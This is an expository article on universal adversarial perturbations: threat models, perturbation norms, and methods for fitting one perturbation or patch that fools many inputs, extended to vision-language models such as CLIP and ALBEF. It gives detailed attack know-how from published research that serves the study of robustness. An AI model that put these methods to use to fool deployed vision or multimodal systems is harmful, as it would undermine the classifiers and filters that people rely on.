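# Universal adversarial perturbations and attacks with no limit on perturbation size

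## Adversarial perturbations and the assumptions made about attackers

An adversarial perturbation is a change an attacker makes to a machine-learning model's input so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Most research concerns image classifiers, and in most of it the attacker computes a separate perturbation for each image. A universal, or input-agnostic, perturbation is one fixed change that the attacker applies to many images.

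In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) made image classifiers count squares. The classifiers sorted photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures of animals and objects. The researchers drew 36-by-36-pixel pictures, each containing one to ten white squares, and put every picture in the middle of the same 299-by-299 frame of coloured pixels. The classifier's label then indicated the number of squares. "White shark", the third label on the ImageNet list, stood for three squares, and "ostrich", the tenth, stood for ten. The researchers did not change the classifier's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. The frame is a universal perturbation, and it is close to the largest one possible because it fills 98.5% of the image with colours the attackers could choose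 freely.

### From pixels to a label, and back

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, x. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a 299-by-299 image has 268,203. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) scales each number to lie between 0 and 1. From x, the network computes one score for each class, called a logit, which can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The predicted label, C(x), is the class with the highest of these numbers.

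Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Each adjustment is based on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input pixels. This gradient has one entry per pixel value, and a positive entry means that raising that value slightly would raise the loss.

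Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack that takes a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the weights, y the correct label and ε the size of the step. The attacker computes the gradient for one image and moves every pixel value up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. The altered image x′ is an adversarial example. In a demonstration on the classifier GoogLeNet, an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed the label from "panda" to "gibbon".

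Such a small change can be enough because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of its n inputs, and the weights have average size m. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εnm. Moving 268,203 inputs by 0.01 each in this way raises it by about 2,682m. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen in them. In a purely linear model, the gradient is the same for every image, so one perturbation would work for all of them. In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image, and an ordinary adversarial perturbation is specific to the image the attacker computed it for.

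Slower methods find smaller changes. Carlini and Wagner search for a perturbation δ that minimises

D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1,

where D measures the distance between the two images, f falls to zero or below exactly when the model outputs the attacker's chosen label, and c sets the balance between the two terms. On an ImageNet classifier called Inception v3, they could force a wrong label by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

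### Measuring size

The distance D is usually a norm of the perturbation. Three are in common use. The L0 norm counts the pixels that change. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ ("L-infinity") norm is the largest change to any one pixel. Take a grey image of only three pixels, with the values (0.2, 0.5, 0.6), and three ways of altering it:

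| Perturbation | Resulting image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.7, 0.8) | 3 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| (0.3, 0, −0.4) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.8, 0, 0) | (1.0, 0.5, 0.6) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The uniform brightening in the top row is the smallest of the three perturbations by L2 and L∞ but the largest by L0, so whether a perturbation counts as "small" depends on the norm. None of the three norms matches human perception exactly, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best.

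A norm bound limits the size of a perturbation δ and is written ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Under an L∞ bound of 0.04, an attacker can change a pixel with the value 0.5 to anything from 0.46 to 0.54, and can change every other pixel in the image by as much. Some researchers fix ε and ask how much damage an attacker can do within it. Others, like Carlini and Wagner, look for the smallest perturbation that causes a chosen error.

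### Threat models

A norm bound is one of several assumptions that make up a threat model, the full statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats a threat model as part of any defence, because nobody can test a claim of security without one. An attacker with no restrictions could rewrite the model's weights, and every defence would fail trivially.

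An attack may be targeted or untargeted. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give the example of a cat picture in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any label other than "cat", and a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose, such as "dog". The fast gradient sign formula above is untargeted. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the targeted version, in which the attacker replaces y with the target label and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for the target. Some targets are much easier to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner report separate results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest. The counting frame doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the label the attacker wants depends on the picture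 inside the frame.

Assumptions about an attacker's knowledge range from white-box to black-box access. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In many papers, the term means only that the attacker has the architecture and weights, which are enough to compute gradients. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge, but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs, either the scores or only the label. Such an attacker can estimate the gradient from repeated queries; recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The attacker can also compute the perturbation on a substitute model and try it on the real one. A gray-box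 attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

An attacker may need access to the classifier's weights only to compute a universal perturbation, not to use it. Elsayed and colleagues needed the weights to compute their frame, but then they only had to place new pictures inside it. Someone without access to the weights could do the same with a copy of the frame.

The last part of a threat model is what the attacker may change. Gilmer and colleagues describe five situations. In the most restrictive, the attacker receives an image and must return a version that people cannot distinguish from the original. In the next, the attacker may alter the image visibly but must preserve its content. For example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match might crop the picture to get past an automatic filter. An attacker may also be allowed to submit any input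 that looks real to a person, or any input with some required content, such as any image of a cat. In the least restrictive situation, the attacker may submit anything.

These choices affect the results so strongly that success rates obtained under different threat models are not comparable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, makes this point about attacks in general. Changing one pixel can mislead a classifier on most 32-by-32 images if the attacker may choose the pixel separately for each image and accepts any wrong label. An attacker who wants one printed pattern to produce one chosen label, on any image and in any position, has to cover far more of the picture.

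### Universal and bounded are separate properties

The standard definition of a universal perturbation comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. They look for a single vector v that meets two conditions:

1. ‖v‖ ≤ ξ, where ξ is a limit on size.
2. C(x + v) ≠ C(x) for at least a chosen share of the images x that the classifier might receive.

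Only the second condition has to do with universality. The first makes the perturbation hard to see, and an attacker could drop it and still have one change that works on most images. But the two arrived together, and later work has often kept them together. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) again writes a norm bound into its definition, while remarking that a universal perturbation can also take the form of a patch. Separating the two properties gives four kinds of attack:

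| | With a norm bound | Without a norm bound |
|---|---|---|
| One image | Fast gradient sign perturbation | Recolouring of a single photograph |
| Many images | Small universal perturbation | Adversarial patch; the counting frame |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues kept their universal perturbations small by setting an L∞ limit of 10 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. They computed a separate perturbation for each of six ImageNet classifiers and tested it on 50,000 images not used in the computation. The fooling rate, meaning the share of inputs whose predicted label changes, was between 78% and 94%. The survey by Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, instead defines the fooling rate as the share of perturbed images that the model labels wrongly. The two figures can differ because a classifier also mislabels some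 clean images. Text has no pixel values to limit, so attacks on models that take both images and text need another kind of bound. In *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), the universal change to a caption is a fixed replacement word, and the number of substitutions is limited.

The recolouring attack comes from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* by Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019). They steered a network that adds colour to black-and-white photographs towards colours that would make a classifier output a chosen label. In one photograph, the road turned from grey to blue and the classifier's label became "tench", a fish, although a car was still plainly visible. The change is large in any of the three norms, but the attackers computed it for that photograph alone.

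An adversarial patch is a universal perturbation that completely replaces the pixels in one region of an image. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) printed one as a sticker in *Adversarial Patch*. A classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but "toaster" with 99% confidence once the sticker was placed beside the banana. The attacker does not need to know what else will be in the scene. A bound on perturbation size means little unless the norm is specified. A patch, for example, has a bounded L0 norm because it changes a limited number of pixels, but there is no limit on how much each of those pixels can change.

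The counting frame is an adversarial program, Elsayed and colleagues' term for a learned perturbation that makes a fixed model perform a new task. This program has no norm bound, but others can. Elsayed and colleagues also used a nearly invisible program to make a photograph classifier recognise handwritten digits, with some loss of accuracy.

### What "unbounded" means

An unbounded perturbation of a digital image is limited only by the range of valid pixel values. In an 8-bit image, these are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Attacks with a norm bound must also respect this range, and both kinds of attack usually do so by clipping any value that falls outside it. On a scale from 0 to 1, an L∞ bound of 1 is the same as no bound, since no valid change could exceed it.

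The formula for an adversarial program can mislead on this point. Elsayed and colleagues define the program as

P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

where W is the list of numbers that the attacker adjusts and M is a mask, equal to 0 where the small picture goes and 1 elsewhere (⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry). The function tanh squeezes any number into the interval from −1 to 1, so P has a limit on its size. But −1 to 1 is also the range to which they had rescaled the classifier's images. Each pixel of the frame can therefore take practically any colour that a pixel can have. Carlini and Wagner use tanh for the same purpose in attacks that do keep the perturbation small, where the separate distance term D does the limiting. The program's training objective includes a penalty on large values of W, to reduce overfitting; this discourages strong colours without ruling any out.

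"Unbounded" is also different from "unrestricted", a word that many papers use for attacks without a norm bound. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as an image that people still label as they did the original, that the model gets wrong, and that people rate as hardly more edited than a real picture. In its study with 346 participants, none of the six attacks tested produced images that passed as unmodified. The contest in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) required no original image and let attackers submit any picture that was unambiguously a bird or a bicycle. The counting frame was not meant to satisfy either rule and would not, because no person would take it for an untouched photograph of anything.

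Researchers disagree about whether a threat model should limit perturbation size. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded attackers are a poor match for real ones but defend them as a precise problem to work on, while Gilmer and colleagues regard most research on defences against small perturbations as a game with no clear link to security. Researchers also disagree about what a universal perturbation is. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe theirs as a single direction in the space of images that moves most images across a boundary between labels. Elsayed and colleagues describe theirs as a program that the network runs on whatever data the attacker supplies. A third view is that the perturbation is an adapter that converts new inputs into a form suited to features the network already has. The three descriptions lead to different expectations about whether the perturbation changes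 how the network processes an input, and about how far an attacker can reuse it.

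## How one perturbation is fitted to many inputs

To compute a universal perturbation, an attacker does roughly what an engineer does to train a network: collect a sample of inputs, choose a loss, and adjust a set of numbers until the average loss over the sample is low. The numbers being adjusted belong to the perturbation, and the network stays fixed. In symbols, the attacker looks for the δ that minimises

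(1/n) · Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δ), tᵢ), with δ in Δ.

Here x₁ to xₙ are the sample inputs, f is the model, and tᵢ is the output the attacker wants for input i. The loss L is low when the model gives that output, and Δ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, such as all those within a norm bound. In a targeted attack, tᵢ is usually the same label for every image, as in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021). In an untargeted attack there is no tᵢ, and the attacker maximises the model's ordinary loss on the correct labels, as in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023).

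The attacker wants δ to work on average over all the inputs the model might receive. Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, write this average as an expectation over the input distribution. Nobody can compute that expectation exactly, so the attacker fits δ to the sample and hopes that it generalises. In practice, perturbations fitted to several thousand images work almost as well on new ones, even though δ has so many adjustable numbers that it could overfit the sample. For a 299-by-299 colour image, it has 268,203, or about 27 for every image in a sample of 10,000.

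Xu and Singh note that a universal perturbation is less effective than a per-image one of the same norm. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) reports that on ImageNet, per-image perturbations can often do considerable damage within an L∞ bound of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, while work on universal perturbations typically allows 10.

### The 2016 algorithm

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not minimise an average loss. Their algorithm assembles the perturbation v from a series of small pushes, one image at a time. The attacker starts with v = 0 and does the following for each image xᵢ in the sample:

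1. Add the current v to xᵢ and check the label. If it has already changed, move on to the next image.
2. If it has not, find the smallest extra push r that changes it: minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to C(xᵢ + v + r) ≠ C(xᵢ).
3. Add r to v.
4. If v now breaks the norm bound, replace it with the nearest vector that satisfies the bound.

The attacker makes repeated passes through the whole sample until the fooling rate on it reaches a chosen level. Step 2 can't be solved exactly for a deep network, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used DeepFool, an approximate method that treats the network as linear around the current image, moves to the boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats from there. Step 4 is a projection. Under an L∞ bound of ξ, it clips every entry of v to the range from −ξ to ξ. Under an L2 bound, it shrinks v to length ξ if v is longer than that.

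Because the check in step 1 includes the current v, each push makes up for what the earlier pushes left undone. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared this method with computing a separate perturbation for each image, adding them all up and rescaling the sum. On the classifier CaffeNet, the sum fooled far fewer images than the algorithm's perturbation at comparable norms.

In the experiment with an L∞ bound of 10, they fitted each perturbation to 10,000 training images, about ten for each ImageNet class. The fooling rates on that sample and on the held-out images were nearly the same:

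| Network | Fooling rate on the sample | Fooling rate on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% |

The largest gap is 1.9 percentage points. With an L2 bound of 2,000, about 4% of the L2 norm of a typical image, held-out fooling rates were between 82.0% and 90.3%. A perturbation fitted to only 500 images for GoogLeNet still fooled more than 30% of the held-out images, although at least half of the 1,000 classes had no image in the sample.

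The algorithm produced a different perturbation each time the researchers shuffled the sample. They compared five of these perturbations for GoogLeNet using the normalised inner product, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. No pair scored above 0.1, though the five patterns looked alike.

### An example with three points

A classifier that takes only two numbers can show the effect of the order. Its score is x₁ − x₂, and it gives one label to positive scores and another to negative ones. The three points are A = (2, 1), with a score of 1; B = (3, 1), with a score of 2; and C = (1, 2), with a score of −1. The perturbation has no norm limit, and a point that lands exactly on the boundary counts as having crossed it. The shortest way to lower a score by s is to subtract s/2 from x₁ and add s/2 to x₂.

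Suppose the attacker takes the points in the order C, A, B. C needs its score raised by 1, so v becomes (0.5, −0.5). This has raised A's score from 1 to 2, so A now needs a push of (−1, 1), and v becomes (−0.5, 0.5). B's score is then 1, which calls for a further (−0.5, 0.5), and v ends at (−1, 1). The table sets this beside the order A, B, C:

| | Order C, A, B | Order A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| v after the first point | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
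| v after the second point | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−1, 1) |
| v after the third point | (−1, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Points fooled at the end | A and B | C |

The algorithm fools two of the three points when it visits them in the order C, A, B, but only one in the order A, B, C. More passes do not help, because v keeps cycling through the same three positions. An attacker who wants to fool two-thirds of the points, and who checks at the end of each pass, would stop after one pass in the first order and never stop in the second. Shafahi and colleagues note that, in general, the algorithm's outer loop is not guaranteed to converge.

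No order of the points could produce a v that fools all three. Adding v changes every score by the same amount, v₁ − v₂, but fooling A and B requires lowering their scores and fooling C requires raising its score. A shared shift therefore can't flip points on both sides of one linear boundary. At most, it can flip every point on one side. A network with 1,000 labels is less restrictive, since one perturbation can push images from many classes into the region of a single label. Images that already have that label then keep it.

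A norm limit makes the attack in this example even harder. With an L∞ bound of 0.5, no perturbation can change the score by more than 1, so the attacker can fool A or C but not B.

### Gradient descent on the average loss

Most later methods optimise the average loss directly. In Shafahi and colleagues' version, the attacker draws a small batch of images, such as 128, adds the current δ to all of them, and computes the gradient of their average loss with respect to δ. The attacker then moves δ one step in the direction that raises the loss, projects it back into the norm ball, and draws the next batch. This avoids searching for the decision boundary near each image, which was the slow part of the 2016 algorithm.

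If all three points of the example are in one batch, their order no longer matters. With the usual cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability, the pulls from A and C exactly cancel at the start. B's weaker pull then determines the direction, and δ moves in the direction that fools A and B.

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a perturbation could in principle reach a very high average loss by making the model extremely wrong about a single image. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap each image's loss at a value β, so that the attacker gains nothing by raising it further. On Inception v3, a cap of 9 gave a stronger attack than no cap.

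They compared their method with the 2016 algorithm on the same 5,000 ImageNet images, with an L∞ bound of 10 and ten passes through the sample for each. The table shows accuracy on held-out images and the computing time:

| | Clean accuracy | After the 2016 algorithm | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v1 | 69.7% | 40.7% (9,856 seconds) | 19.8% (482 seconds) |
| VGG-16 | 70.9% | 36.0% (6,076 seconds) | 22.5% (953 seconds) |

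The 2016 algorithm might have narrowed the gap with more passes, but it had already used 6 to 20 times as much computing time. Shafahi and colleagues reported accuracy instead of the fooling rate because the fooling rate also rises when a perturbation corrects one of the classifier's mistakes.

The rule used for each step also affects how well the perturbation works. One test used a classifier with 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 pictures in ten classes. Under an L∞ bound of 8, plain gradient steps lowered its accuracy to 42.6%. Steps that used only the sign of each gradient entry, as in the fast gradient sign method, lowered it to 13.8%, and two other common step rules did about as well.

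More recent work has tried to make the fitted perturbation depend less on the particular model and sample. The methods described so far all use one fixed set of weights. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that this wastes information. While fitting the perturbation, they keep adjusting the training images and their own copy of the model, so the perturbation has to work as both change. The model under attack stays the same. They start with easier versions of the problem and work up to harder ones.

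### Generator networks

An attacker can train a second network, called a generator, to produce δ instead of adjusting its pixels directly. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues use this method in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017). They feed a fixed pattern of random noise into the generator, scale its output down to meet the norm bound, add the result to a batch of images, clip the images to the valid range and pass them to the classifier. They then backpropagate the loss through the frozen classifier to update the generator's weights. After training, the attacker keeps the one pattern that the generator produces from the fixed noise and can discard the generator.

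With an L2 bound of 2,000, Poursaeed and colleagues' method raised the fooling rate from the 2016 algorithm's 90.3% to 93.9% on VGG-16 and from 84.5% to 94.9% on VGG-19. On ResNet-152 it did worse, with 79.5% compared to the 2016 algorithm's 88.5%. Under an L∞ bound of 10, its fooling rate was 2 to 5 percentage points higher on the three networks compared. Poursaeed and colleagues also fitted targeted perturbations, which had hardly worked on ImageNet before. Over ten randomly chosen target labels, an average of 52.0% of images received the target label.

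Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, draw new noise at every step, so that their generator learns to produce many different universal perturbations. They also add a term to the loss that penalizes the perturbation's size. They start with a perturbation at a tenth of the permitted size and let it grow whenever progress stalls. Generators trained on changing noise did about as well as those trained on one fixed pattern, so variety does not seem to make the attack less effective. *NAG* (2017) takes a similar approach, with a term in the loss that rewards differences between the perturbations.

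Hayes and Danezis write that their method consistently outperforms the 2016 algorithm. Their results support this for the L∞ norm, where their method did better on held-out images in all six comparisons. Under the L2 norm, the 2016 algorithm did better in four of the six, mostly by small margins. Much of a generator's advantage therefore probably depends on the setting. The 2016 algorithm is also a slow and erratic baseline, so beating it is little evidence that a generator is better than plain gradient descent.

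Hayes and Danezis also varied the number of images used to train the generator. With 50 CIFAR-10 images, five from each class, it fooled the classifier on 17.1% of held-out images. The rate rose to 80.2% with 10,000 training images and about 85% with all 50,000. A method by Mopuri and colleagues uses no images and instead looks for a perturbation that produces strong activity in every layer of the network. When Hayes and Danezis tested it on three ImageNet classifiers, it caused errors on 34% to 41% of images, about half the rate of the methods that used data.

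### Singular vectors of a hidden layer

In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) choose one hidden layer and look for the small change to the input that disturbs that layer most. Their method needs only a few images and doesn't use labels or the network's output.

Let fᵢ(x) be the list of numbers that layer i computes from image x. For a small perturbation v,

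fᵢ(x + v) − fᵢ(x) ≈ Jᵢ(x) v,

where Jᵢ(x) is the layer's Jacobian, a table that gives the rate at which each of the layer's numbers changes with each pixel value. The perturbation that disturbs the layer most is the v that maximises ‖Jᵢ(x) v‖_q among all v with ‖v‖_p = 1. Mathematicians call it a singular vector of the matrix. To make it universal, Khrulkov and Oseledets stack the Jacobians of several images on top of one another and find the singular vector of the whole stack. They chose p = ∞, to match the usual bound on pixel changes, and q = 10.

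For 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19, the stacked matrix would take about 30 terabytes to store. The researchers avoid storing it by using a form of the power method, which needs only products of the matrix with a vector. Standard software can compute these from gradients. They start from an arbitrary v and multiply it by the matrix to get the layer's responses. They then raise the large responses relative to the small ones, multiply by the transposed matrix to get back to pixels, and rescale. With p = ∞, the last step keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the full amount allowed. About 60 rounds of these steps are enough.

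At an L∞ size of 10, the best perturbations fitted to 64 images fooled VGG-19 on 60% of the 50,000 test images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet-50 on 44%. Larger samples made little difference. Perturbations fitted to only 16 images fooled VGG-19 on 56%, compared with the 77.8% that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached on the same network with 10,000 images.

Also, a perturbation that disturbs a layer more strongly doesn't always change the label of more inputs. The singular value measures how strongly the perturbation disturbs a layer. In VGG-19, the layer with the best fooling rate had a singular value of 785, while a later layer had one of 3,064 and a fooling rate of only 52%. In general, layers near the input gave better perturbations than layers near the output.

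### Vision-language models

Recent work has extended these methods to models that handle both images and text. Many of these models have one encoder for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves an image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. A user can then search for the caption that best matches an image, or the image that best matches a caption. There are no fixed classes, so the attacker defines the loss using distances between embeddings.

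*One Perturbation is Enough* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that reverses the model's own training objective. Fang, Kong and colleagues developed it after trying to push each perturbed image away from its own captions, using both the 2016 method and the generator of Poursaeed and colleagues. The generator did better, but both gave unsatisfactory results. The new attack treats each image's real captions as mismatches, and treats the captions furthest from the image in a random batch as matches. A generator learns a perturbation that moves images away from their real captions and towards the distant ones. A second term in the loss pushes each perturbed image away from its clean version. The L∞ bound is 12/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attacker may also replace one word of the caption.

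On six models, the attack made 72% to 97% of previously successful caption searches fail, compared with 47% to 90% for the adapted generator of Poursaeed and colleagues. When Fang and colleagues picked the false matches at random, the attack's success rate on the model ALBEF fell from 90% to 62%, which is lower than the 76% they got by dropping the part of the loss that uses them.

*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* returns to adjusting the pixels directly, by gradient steps on small batches. Such steps may settle on a perturbation that suits only the model used for fitting, so before each update the attacker takes a few trial steps ahead and computes the gradients there. The actual step combines the current gradient with the previous one and, at a lower weight, the average of the gradients ahead. Looking two steps ahead raised the computing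 time from 229 to 553 seconds. On ALBEF, the attack succeeded in 92% of caption searches, against 84% for the method of Fang and colleagues in the same test. On one version of the model CLIP, it reached 91%, slightly below the 92% of a simpler attack that changed only the image. Looking ahead helps mainly on models that the attacker did not use for fitting.

Part of the success of both methods comes from changing the text. Without the replaced word, the later attack's success rate on that version of CLIP dropped to 80%. Comparing these methods with image-only attacks therefore doesn't show how effective the image perturbation is on its own.

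The samples used in this work are fairly small. *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2024) fits each of its perturbations, some covering the whole image and some only a patch, to 1,000 images and their captions. *LAMP* (2026) extends the problem to models that take several images in one prompt. These models' answers can depend on the order of the images, so the attacker has different orders to average over as well.

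### The adversarial patch

Because a patch replaces pixels instead of adding to them, Brown and colleagues define an operator A(p, x, l, t), which takes the patch p, applies a transformation t such as a rotation or a change of scale, and pastes the result into image x at location l. The patch is the p that maximises

E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))],

where ŷ is the target label and the expectation E is an average over random images, locations and transformations. At each step, the attacker pastes the current patch into images at random positions, sizes and angles, computes the gradient with respect to the patch alone, and adjusts it. Averaging over images makes the patch universal. Averaging over positions, scales and rotations lets it survive being printed and photographed from somewhere the attacker did not plan for.

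The researchers used five ImageNet classifiers to test patches meant to produce the label "toaster". They fitted one patch to a single classifier and tested it on that classifier, and fitted another to all five and tested it on all five. In a black-box test, they fitted a patch to four classifiers and tested it on the fifth. As a control, they used an ordinary picture of a toaster. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random locations into 400 test images. The fitted patches were far more effective than the ordinary picture, so the attack does more than put a recognisable object into the scene.

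"Adversarial Patch" also describes a patch disguised by keeping it close to a tie-dye pattern in the shape of a peace sign, which kept much of its effect. Results were more limited in the physical world. The paper recommends keeping the printed sticker within 20 degrees of upright. Against a phone app not used in the fitting, the sticker worked only some of the time, and only when it filled a large part of the picture.

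Averaging over transformations also helps with small perturbations. Xu and Singh consider an attacker who puts a transparent sticker on a camera lens, where the pattern may end up rotated, shifted or faded. They found that ordinary universal perturbations often stop working after such changes. Their method tests each candidate under 738 random transformations, enough to estimate the share under which it still works to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The resulting perturbations were up to 23% more robust than those from existing methods.

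### Fitting without a norm limit

When an attacker drops the norm limit, all these methods lose the projection step but still clip each perturbed image to the range of valid pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, adding 1 to a pixel value and clipping always gives 1, and subtracting 1 always gives 0. An attacker free to change every pixel this much could therefore turn every input into the same picture. Fitting a perturbation that works on every input would then be trivial, because the attacker would only need to find one picture with the desired label.

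When perturbation size has no limit, the problem is interesting only if something else protects part of the input. A patch covers a limited area, so the rest of the input stays unchanged. With the counting frame of Elsayed and colleagues, the task protects the squares in the middle, because the label has to depend on them.

In the three-point example, a shift of (−1, 1) already fools A and B, but an uncapped cross-entropy loss keeps rising as the shift grows, so gradient ascent would never settle. A norm bound normally stops this growth. Without one, the attacker has to rely on a cap on the loss or on the limits of the pixel range. The singular-vector method is harder to adapt because it relies on an approximation that holds only for small changes. The direction that disturbs a layer most when the perturbation is small may not be the best one when it is large.

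In other respects, a looser limit makes fitting easier. The clearest figures come from an experiment by Poursaeed and colleagues on a network that labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. The attack had to make the network output one fixed map of labels, whatever the scene. The table gives the share of pixels that received the intended label:

| L∞ bound (0–255 scale) | One perturbation for all images | A separate perturbation for each image |
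|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79.5% | 87.0% |
| 10 | 92.1% | 96.3% |
| 20 | 97.2% | 98.2% |

The disadvantage of using one perturbation for all inputs shrinks from 7.5 points to 1 as the bound rises. Similarly, Fang and colleagues found that their attack lost most of its strength at a bound of 4/255, which they attributed to the perturbation being too small to carry the information it needs to work on varied inputs. The improvement slowed between 12/255 and 16/255. Hayes and Danezis found that the success of targeted attacks follows an S-shaped curve as the permitted size grows. Their explanation is that some images have almost as high a probability for the target label as for the correct one and change label at small perturbation sizes, while for others the two probabilities differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

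These curves flatten well before the perturbation reaches the limits of the pixel range. Removing the limit on perturbation size would add little to what a bound of 20 already allows when the attack only has to change the output on digital images. It matters more for harder attacks, such as a printed patch.

This freedom makes the perturbation easier to see, and the type of limit determines what it looks like. When Poursaeed and colleagues used an L2 bound, their generator concentrated the change in one corner of the image, in a pattern that looked somewhat like a bird. When they used an L∞ bound, which limits each pixel separately, it spread the change over the whole image.

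## What outputs the attacker has to specify

An attacker may have to decide what the model should output at two different times: while fitting the perturbation, and later, when using it on a new input. A per-image attack always involves a new computation. As Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out, each new image calls for a fresh optimisation with full knowledge of the model, and if the attack is targeted, the attacker must also pick a target for that image. With a universal perturbation, the attacker makes all these choices during fitting and afterwards only adds the finished pattern. Universal attacks differ in how much the attacker has to specify during fitting:

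| Attack | What the attacker specifies during fitting | Output on a new input |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Nothing beyond the model's own predictions | A changed label that the attacker did not choose |
| Disturbing internal features | Nothing | A changed label that the attacker did not choose |
| One fixed target | One output | That output |
| Class-discriminative | Which classes to attack, and sometimes an output for each | Depends on the input's class |
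| New task | The right answers for a set of examples | An answer that the attacker may not know |

### Untargeted attacks

The 2016 condition for a universal perturbation, C(x + v) ≠ C(x), compares two predictions of the same model. The correct label does not appear in it, so an attacker can use unlabelled images. The same is true of the loss that Hayes and Danezis use to train their generator. Leaving out its penalty on size, Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Survey*, give it in roughly this form:

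log p_c(x + δ) − max log pᵢ(x + δ), over all labels i other than c.

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to label i, and c is the label it gave to the clean image. The loss is positive while c has the highest probability and negative once another label has a higher one. Some attackers, including Shafahi and colleagues, use the correct label instead of c, which makes a difference only for images the model already gets wrong.

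The attacker does not control which wrong label the model outputs. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded the labels GoogLeNet gave to perturbed images from each ImageNet class, they found that it assigned most classes to one of a few "dominant" labels. Their algorithm did not specify these labels.

### Fitting without labels or images

Some methods ignore the model's output altogether, such as the singular-vector method of Khrulkov and Oseledets. Fast Feature Fool, a method of Mopuri and colleagues that Chaubey and colleagues describe, needs neither labels nor images. The attacker feeds the perturbation into the network by itself and minimises

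−log (a₁(δ) · a₂(δ) · … · a_K(δ)), within an L∞ bound,

where aᵢ(δ) is the average activity in layer i. Because the activities are multiplied together, a single quiet layer keeps the product small, so the attacker has to raise the activity of all the layers. The hope is that this activity will drown out whatever a real image produces. The attacker still needs the network's weights to compute the gradients.

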